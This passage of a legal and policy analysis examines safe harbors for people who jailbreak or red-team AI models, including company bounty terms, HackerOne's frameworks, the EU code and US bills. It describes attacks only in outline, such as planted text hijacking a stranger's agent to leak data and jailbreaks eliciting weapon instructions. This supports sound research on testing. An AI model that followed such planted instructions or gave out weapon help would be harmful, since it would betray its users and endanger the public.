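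The definition of good faith also causes difficulty because it requires a "security flaw or vulnerability". A jailbreak that makes an agent reveal someone's email fits easily, but getting a chatbot to produce racist abuse fits less well, because nobody has broken into anything and no data has leaked. HackerOne's 2022 guidance covered only security research. The current version has a separate statement on protecting good-faith AI research "even if it does not constitute traditional security research". Lawmakers who copied the software definition would probably leave out studies of bias and many other harmful outputs.

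If the company whose chatbot the academic tests adopted IBM's terms and expressly extended them to jailbreaks, she would know before she began that her test did not breach the contract, and the company would have no CFAA claim against her. The company could do this without legislation. The same policy could protect the bounty hunter if he attacked only his own agent, but it would not protect the crowdworker, because his images are illegal.

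## Proposed safe harbors for AI research

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues drafted a promise for AI companies to make to outside researchers. A legal safe harbor would protect researchers from lawsuits, and a technical safe harbor would protect their accounts. The proposal resembles the disclosure policies that protect security researchers, but it also covers testing for any output that a company's usage policy forbids, such as hate speech or weapon instructions. Companies have since adopted parts of the proposal, but mostly for non-academic testing.

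### The 2024 proposal, clause by clause

In the legal safe harbor, the company promises not to sue, or threaten to sue, anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure policy. Four clauses spell this out:

1. The company will not bring a claim under Section 1201 against a researcher who circumvents the measures protecting its services.
2. It considers the research authorized under the CFAA and similar state laws.
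3. It waives any terms that would forbid the research, but only for that research.
4. If somebody else takes the researcher to court, the company will make it known that she acted in good faith.

The paper describes this as protection from civil liability only, though in practice the second clause would also make a CFAA prosecution difficult. No clause could legalize an image that is a crime to make. For such content, Longpre and colleagues recommended that governments write safe harbors of their own, and warned that guaranteeing them might take a statute.

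The technical safe harbor addresses a more likely penalty, the loss of an account. The company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, and could not restrict a study because the results might hurt its interests. It would run an access program with independent, timely review of applications. Suspended researchers could appeal through a transparent process, and the company would reinstate those it had penalized for good-faith work.

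In return, a researcher would test only the systems that the policy lists and report flaws promptly. She would have to avoid disrupting the service, destroying data or harming other users. If she came across someone else's data, she would have to stop, report it and delete her copies. She would keep the details of a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for longer if publishing them would break the law. The academic could easily accept these terms because she never meant to publish the weapon instructions.

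Researchers would not need prior approval to rely on the legal safe harbor. Protection would depend on their conduct rather than their identity, an approach that Longpre and colleagues took from an earlier proposal for research on social media. Students and hobbyists could therefore use it as well as professors. But if the company disputed a researcher's good faith, she would have to justify her conduct afterward, in court if necessary, so no one could be certain of protection until challenged. For this reason, Longpre and colleagues' most important condition is that the company must not be the sole judge of good faith.

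Accounts are harder to protect this way, because an automated system may suspend a researcher long before anyone asks about her motives. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let trusted universities, government bodies or nonprofits decide which researchers get access. Each organization would have its own keys to the company's models and be responsible for any misuse, which the company could trace through the keys. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that companies might choose only a few partners and leave out the more critical ones.

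A company that wants to keep control over access could instead publish its criteria, answer every application within a set time and give reasons for its decisions. It would also need a fair appeals process, ideally with an independent reviewer.

### The open letter and the work on reporting flaws

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter released with the proposal, according to Stanford HAI. OpenAI had already responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", according to a post published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The academic's study seems to fit the second phrase, but the researchers who made the proposal thought the scope of the protection remained ambiguous.

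Leading AI companies promised the White House in July 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. In February 2025 Stanford HAI described their progress as uneven, saying that some paid for reports of security flaws but few offered concrete protection for safety research.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and a larger group that included security specialists, proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. It also proposed disclosure programs that would accept every kind of flaw and protect the people who report them, and a shared system for passing a report to all the companies it might affect. A researcher whose jailbreak works on several companies' models would then have to report it only once.

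### HackerOne's request to the Justice Department

In April 2024 HackerOne asked the Justice Department to extend its 2022 policy against charging people for good-faith security research. HackerOne's *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* (2024) points out that people also test AI systems for bias, toxic content and misinformation, which the policy may not cover. HackerOne asked the department to protect this research explicitly and to help develop common expectations for independent testing. It also asked for a way to share information about AI flaws, like the one that already exists for cyber threats.

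The department does not appear to have acted on the request. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that HackerOne turned to industry because there had been no further guidance.

The gap mainly affects people who continue after a company has told them in writing to stop, since the 2022 policy already covers a mere breach of a public service's terms. After such a notice, the policy would still cover someone looking for a security flaw but might not cover someone measuring racial bias.

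### The Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor

HackerOne (2026) launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on January 20, 2026. It is a standard promise that HackerOne's customers can adopt for their AI systems. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, not take legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms, and support the researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorized work.

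HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for customers, says the framework covers work such as probing a model's behavior, unintended outputs, safety bypasses and weaknesses in robustness. A jailbreak is a safety bypass, so the framework fits the academic's work much more closely than the older safe harbor for security research does. Its promises resemble the legal half of the 2024 proposal. HackerOne lists no promise to keep researchers' accounts open, so a company could apparently honor the framework and still suspend her account.

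The safe harbor applies only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. For example, a bank that adopts it for a customer service chatbot running on OpenAI's model could authorize tests of the chatbot, but could not waive OpenAI's rules against attacking the model. Adopting the safe harbor does not add systems to a company's testing program, so researchers still have to check which systems the program lists.

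HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor by default for new customers, but they have to opt in to the AI version. Once they opt in, they need HackerOne's staff to turn it off, which should prevent a company from dropping it hastily after an embarrassing report.

The launch announcement names Anthropic, General Motors and Goldman Sachs among the organizations that use HackerOne, but does not identify any of them as adopters of the AI safe harbor. The AI safe harbor field is empty in the public record of Anthropic's bounty terms from May 2026. No major AI developer is known to have adopted it. Adoption may also be slow elsewhere, since only 29% of the public programs counted in pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) had the older safe harbor about four years after its launch.

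### What the main AI companies protect now

OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems in March 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). It pays for planted text that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful, if the attack works at least half the time. It also covers other harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's confidential information and ways of evading an account ban. General jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI periodically runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks, and researchers can apply to join them.

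OpenAI may reward a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second condition may explain why it treats jailbreaks differently. Engineers can often stop a particular agent from following a particular kind of planted text, but a general weakness in a model's refusals may have no such fix.

Outside these programs, OpenAI's usage policies now forbid unsolicited safety testing. It is unclear how that ban fits with the protection for academic safety research that the company announced in 2024. OpenAI still says on its security page that it values hackers who act in good faith, but refers them to the bounty program for the rules.

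Anthropic's main bounty also excludes jailbreaks and harmful content, although the company asks people to report them by email. Under its May 2026 terms, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who, in its "sole determination", made a good-faith effort to follow the policy. It will generally presume good faith if they follow its guidelines, which include obeying all applicable laws. Someone who emails a jailbreak found outside the program therefore has no clear promise that Anthropic won't act on her breach of the usage policy. Anthropic is unlikely to sue her for sending a report it asked for, but it could close her account.

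The terms also require researchers to get written confirmation from Anthropic before they tell anyone else about a flaw. The company says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing, but it sets no deadline for confirming. It lets researchers report similar flaws to other companies.

Anthropic has run separate programs for some jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes one that offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many topics. Participants attacked an unreleased safeguard meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After restoring access to Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, Anthropic also opened a program for jailbreaks that unlock the model's hacking abilities.

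Google and SpaceXSI still prohibit jailbreaking without their permission. When Google opened a bounty for its AI products in October 2025, it excluded jailbreaks and asked people to report them through the products.

A researcher can also ask to become an invited tester. CyberScoop describes OpenAI's network of outside red teamers, whom the company vets and assigns to projects as it chooses. Some contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. Their permission to test is much clearer than that of an academic working independently, but they may not be able to choose their own research questions as the academic does.

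### The European code of practice

In Europe, several of the same companies have made a broader promise by signing the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025). The EU's AI Act places safety duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and they can follow the code to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

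Under that chapter, companies must normally give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and in some cases to versions with fewer safeguards. They must not retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing the models or publishing the results. The protection depends on five conditions:

- The evaluator does not deliberately disrupt the service without permission.
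- She does not deliberately misuse confidential user data.
- She does not deliberately use her access in a way that seriously endangers public safety.
- She does not use her findings to threaten anyone.
- She follows the company's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

This covers both parts of the 2024 proposal, since suspending an evaluator's account because of her findings would count as technical retaliation. The time limit is also better for researchers than Anthropic's bounty terms, which set none.

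However, the promise seems to protect only evaluators to whom a company has given access under the code. The company selects them, so a researcher who jailbreaks a model from an ordinary account probably gains no protection. The chapter also concerns large-scale dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control over AI, so a company could turn away someone who wants to study racist abuse. An evaluator could complain to the European Commission's AI Office if a company retaliated, but she may not be able to enforce the code in court, because it sets out what companies do to satisfy regulators.

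### State and federal proposals in the United States

American states have regulated AI developers but given testers little protection. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten bills in seven states, four of which had become law, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. The bills create no offense for researchers, but they also contain no safe harbor for good-faith security research that uses an advanced AI model.

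Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for hackers, asked about people who use a model to test something else, such as a company's network. Its finding does not directly concern an academic who attacks the model itself. But the bills mainly require large developers to publish safety plans, assess catastrophic risks and report incidents, and they do not appear to give uninvited testers of AI models any rights either.

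The bills could also make research harder indirectly. Most of them require developers to plan for cyberattacks that could seriously hurt or kill at least dozens of people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Ordinary research falls far below that threshold, but a cautious developer may block any request that looks like hacking, even if the user has permission to hack the system. Disclose.io presents this effect as an inference and notes that AI companies refused such requests before anyone drafted the bills.

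Connecticut comes closest to solving the problem. It defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorized or exceeds authorization and that impairs data or a system, so an authorized test is not a cyberattack. But a safe harbor would forbid developers to treat that test as misuse, and Connecticut does not.

In Washington, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argued that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but has not done the same for AI safety research. The federal proposals of 2026 concentrate on approved evaluators instead:

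- The Institute for Law & AI describes a bill known as GAAIA. It would give $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates AI models, and let it oversee independent organizations that audit developers.
- Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. They would test developers' models periodically and report the gravest imminent dangers within 72 hours.
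- In November 2026 three members of the House released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety plans and incident reports. One sponsor said it would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work.

The announcement of the SAFE AI Act, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), does not mention protection for independent researchers. The sponsors were still asking experts to comment on the text, so they could still add this protection. No federal law currently gives AI testers a general safe harbor.

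### Whom each kind of protection binds

These proposals, together with the protections that security researchers already have, follow four models:

| | Company promise | Prosecution policy | Statutory exception | Licensing of testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | HackerOne's AI safe harbor | The 2022 US policy on the CFAA | Belgium's law on security research | The UK technology testing defence, once ministers make regulations |
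| Who must respect it | The company that makes it | Federal prosecutors, but researchers can't enforce it | Courts and prosecutors, for the laws it covers | Courts and prosecutors, for the offenses it covers |
| Who can use it | Anyone who follows the company's rules | Anyone who meets the definition of good faith | Anyone who meets the statute's conditions | Only testers the government has approved |
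| What it leaves open | Content crimes and claims by other people | Lawsuits, suspensions and state charges | Other laws, other countries and often suspensions | The company's terms and control of access |

For most AI research, the most useful safe harbor is a company's promise not to close researchers' accounts or sue them, because the company controls the accounts and has the clearest claim for breach of contract. Such a promise is also the quickest safe harbor to arrange. A researcher who relied on a published promise would have a good argument against a company that later sued her, but the company can usually withdraw the promise for future work.

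A legislature could remove that weakness by requiring large developers to offer a safe harbor, or by making terms that forbid good-faith testing unenforceable. It would have to deal with account suspensions separately, because a company that cannot sue a researcher can still block her access.

Only a statute, or a license under one, can reliably protect people who test safeguards against sexual images of children.

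### Objections and replies

Longpre and colleagues argue that malicious users could not gain protection just by claiming to be researchers, because a safe harbor protects only people who obey the law, follow the disclosure policy and can justify their conduct afterward. Someone who extracted weapon instructions and told nobody would not qualify.

A company can wait for the facts before it sues, but when it notices someone extracting weapon instructions, it has to decide quickly whether to suspend her account. By the time a reviewer reads her explanation, she may have what she wanted. A technical safe harbor therefore has to let the company suspend first and restore access after a prompt review, unless somebody has vetted the researcher in advance. The 2024 proposal allows for both advance vetting and review after suspension, but even a short suspension might disrupt a study already under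 way.

Protecting researchers could also help jailbreaks spread, if it leads more people to publish them. Publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity rating on Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities. A technique that is already public gets the highest score for how easily attackers can find it, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero.

A waiting period before publication answers this objection only if the developer can repair the model. If the developer can't, the researcher can still publish which models failed and how often, without the prompts. Her results would then be harder to check, although an independent body could keep the prompts and share them with people it trusted.

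Companies may be unwilling to let outsiders decide who can attack their models. They have had more reason to worry since June 2026, when a reported jailbreak led the Commerce Department to restrict two of Anthropic's models. A developer might fear that a careless student at a partner university would cause the next such order. Longpre and colleagues point out that the company would keep some control and could trace misuse to the university's keys. But a university responsible for all misuse may approve only its safest projects, which would defeat much of the purpose.

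Licensing reassures companies and governments, but it excludes people without an institution behind them. Excluding them may be acceptable for tests involving illegal sexual images, but it is much harder to justify for tests of bias or insults, which need no secure laboratory. Outsiders have also found flaws that companies' own teams missed, and a licensing body may not recognize which applicants would be useful critics.

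Approved evaluators may not be fully independent. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results. That rule would bar developers from paying directly for a favorable result, but an evaluator who hopes for another contract would still have a reason to be lenient. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by having the government choose or pay the evaluators, and by also protecting researchers whom developers did not invite.

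### The academic and the bounty hunter under each model

If the company that runs the academic's chatbot had adopted the full 2024 proposal, she could test the chatbot from her ordinary account. She would have to report the jailbreak promptly and wait about 90 days before publishing the details. If an automated system suspended her, she could appeal on the ground that she was doing research, without having to claim that the company had made a mistake. HackerOne's AI safe harbor would give her similar protection from a lawsuit, but not necessarily from suspension.

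Under the companies' current terms, a researcher who plans to elicit weapons-related content would do best to apply to a private program on weapons before starting. If accepted, she would have permission, but she might have to accept the company's choice of model and its rules on publication.

A broader policy of not prosecuting researchers would add little to the protection university researchers already have. A statutory exception would help them more if it covered harmful outputs as well as security flaws. Under a licensing scheme, their universities would probably have to apply for them, and they might wait months for permission to do work that takes an afternoon.

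OpenAI's safety bounty covers the kind of attack the bounty hunter makes, but he could lose the protection because of his method. He planted text that took over a stranger's agent, and the 2024 proposal forbids researchers to harm users or violate their privacy. Anthropic's bounty terms also forbid attacks that compromise anyone else's account.

A researcher who attacked only his own agent would be in a much better position because he would qualify for most companies' safe harbor promises. He would still need permission from any other company whose service the test involved.

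A statutory exception like Belgium's would probably protect that careful version of the test, but not the original, because taking over a stranger's account was neither necessary nor proportionate. Licensing would suit him least, because he works alone and chooses targets as he finds them, and a government would probably want to know beforehand who was testing which system and why.
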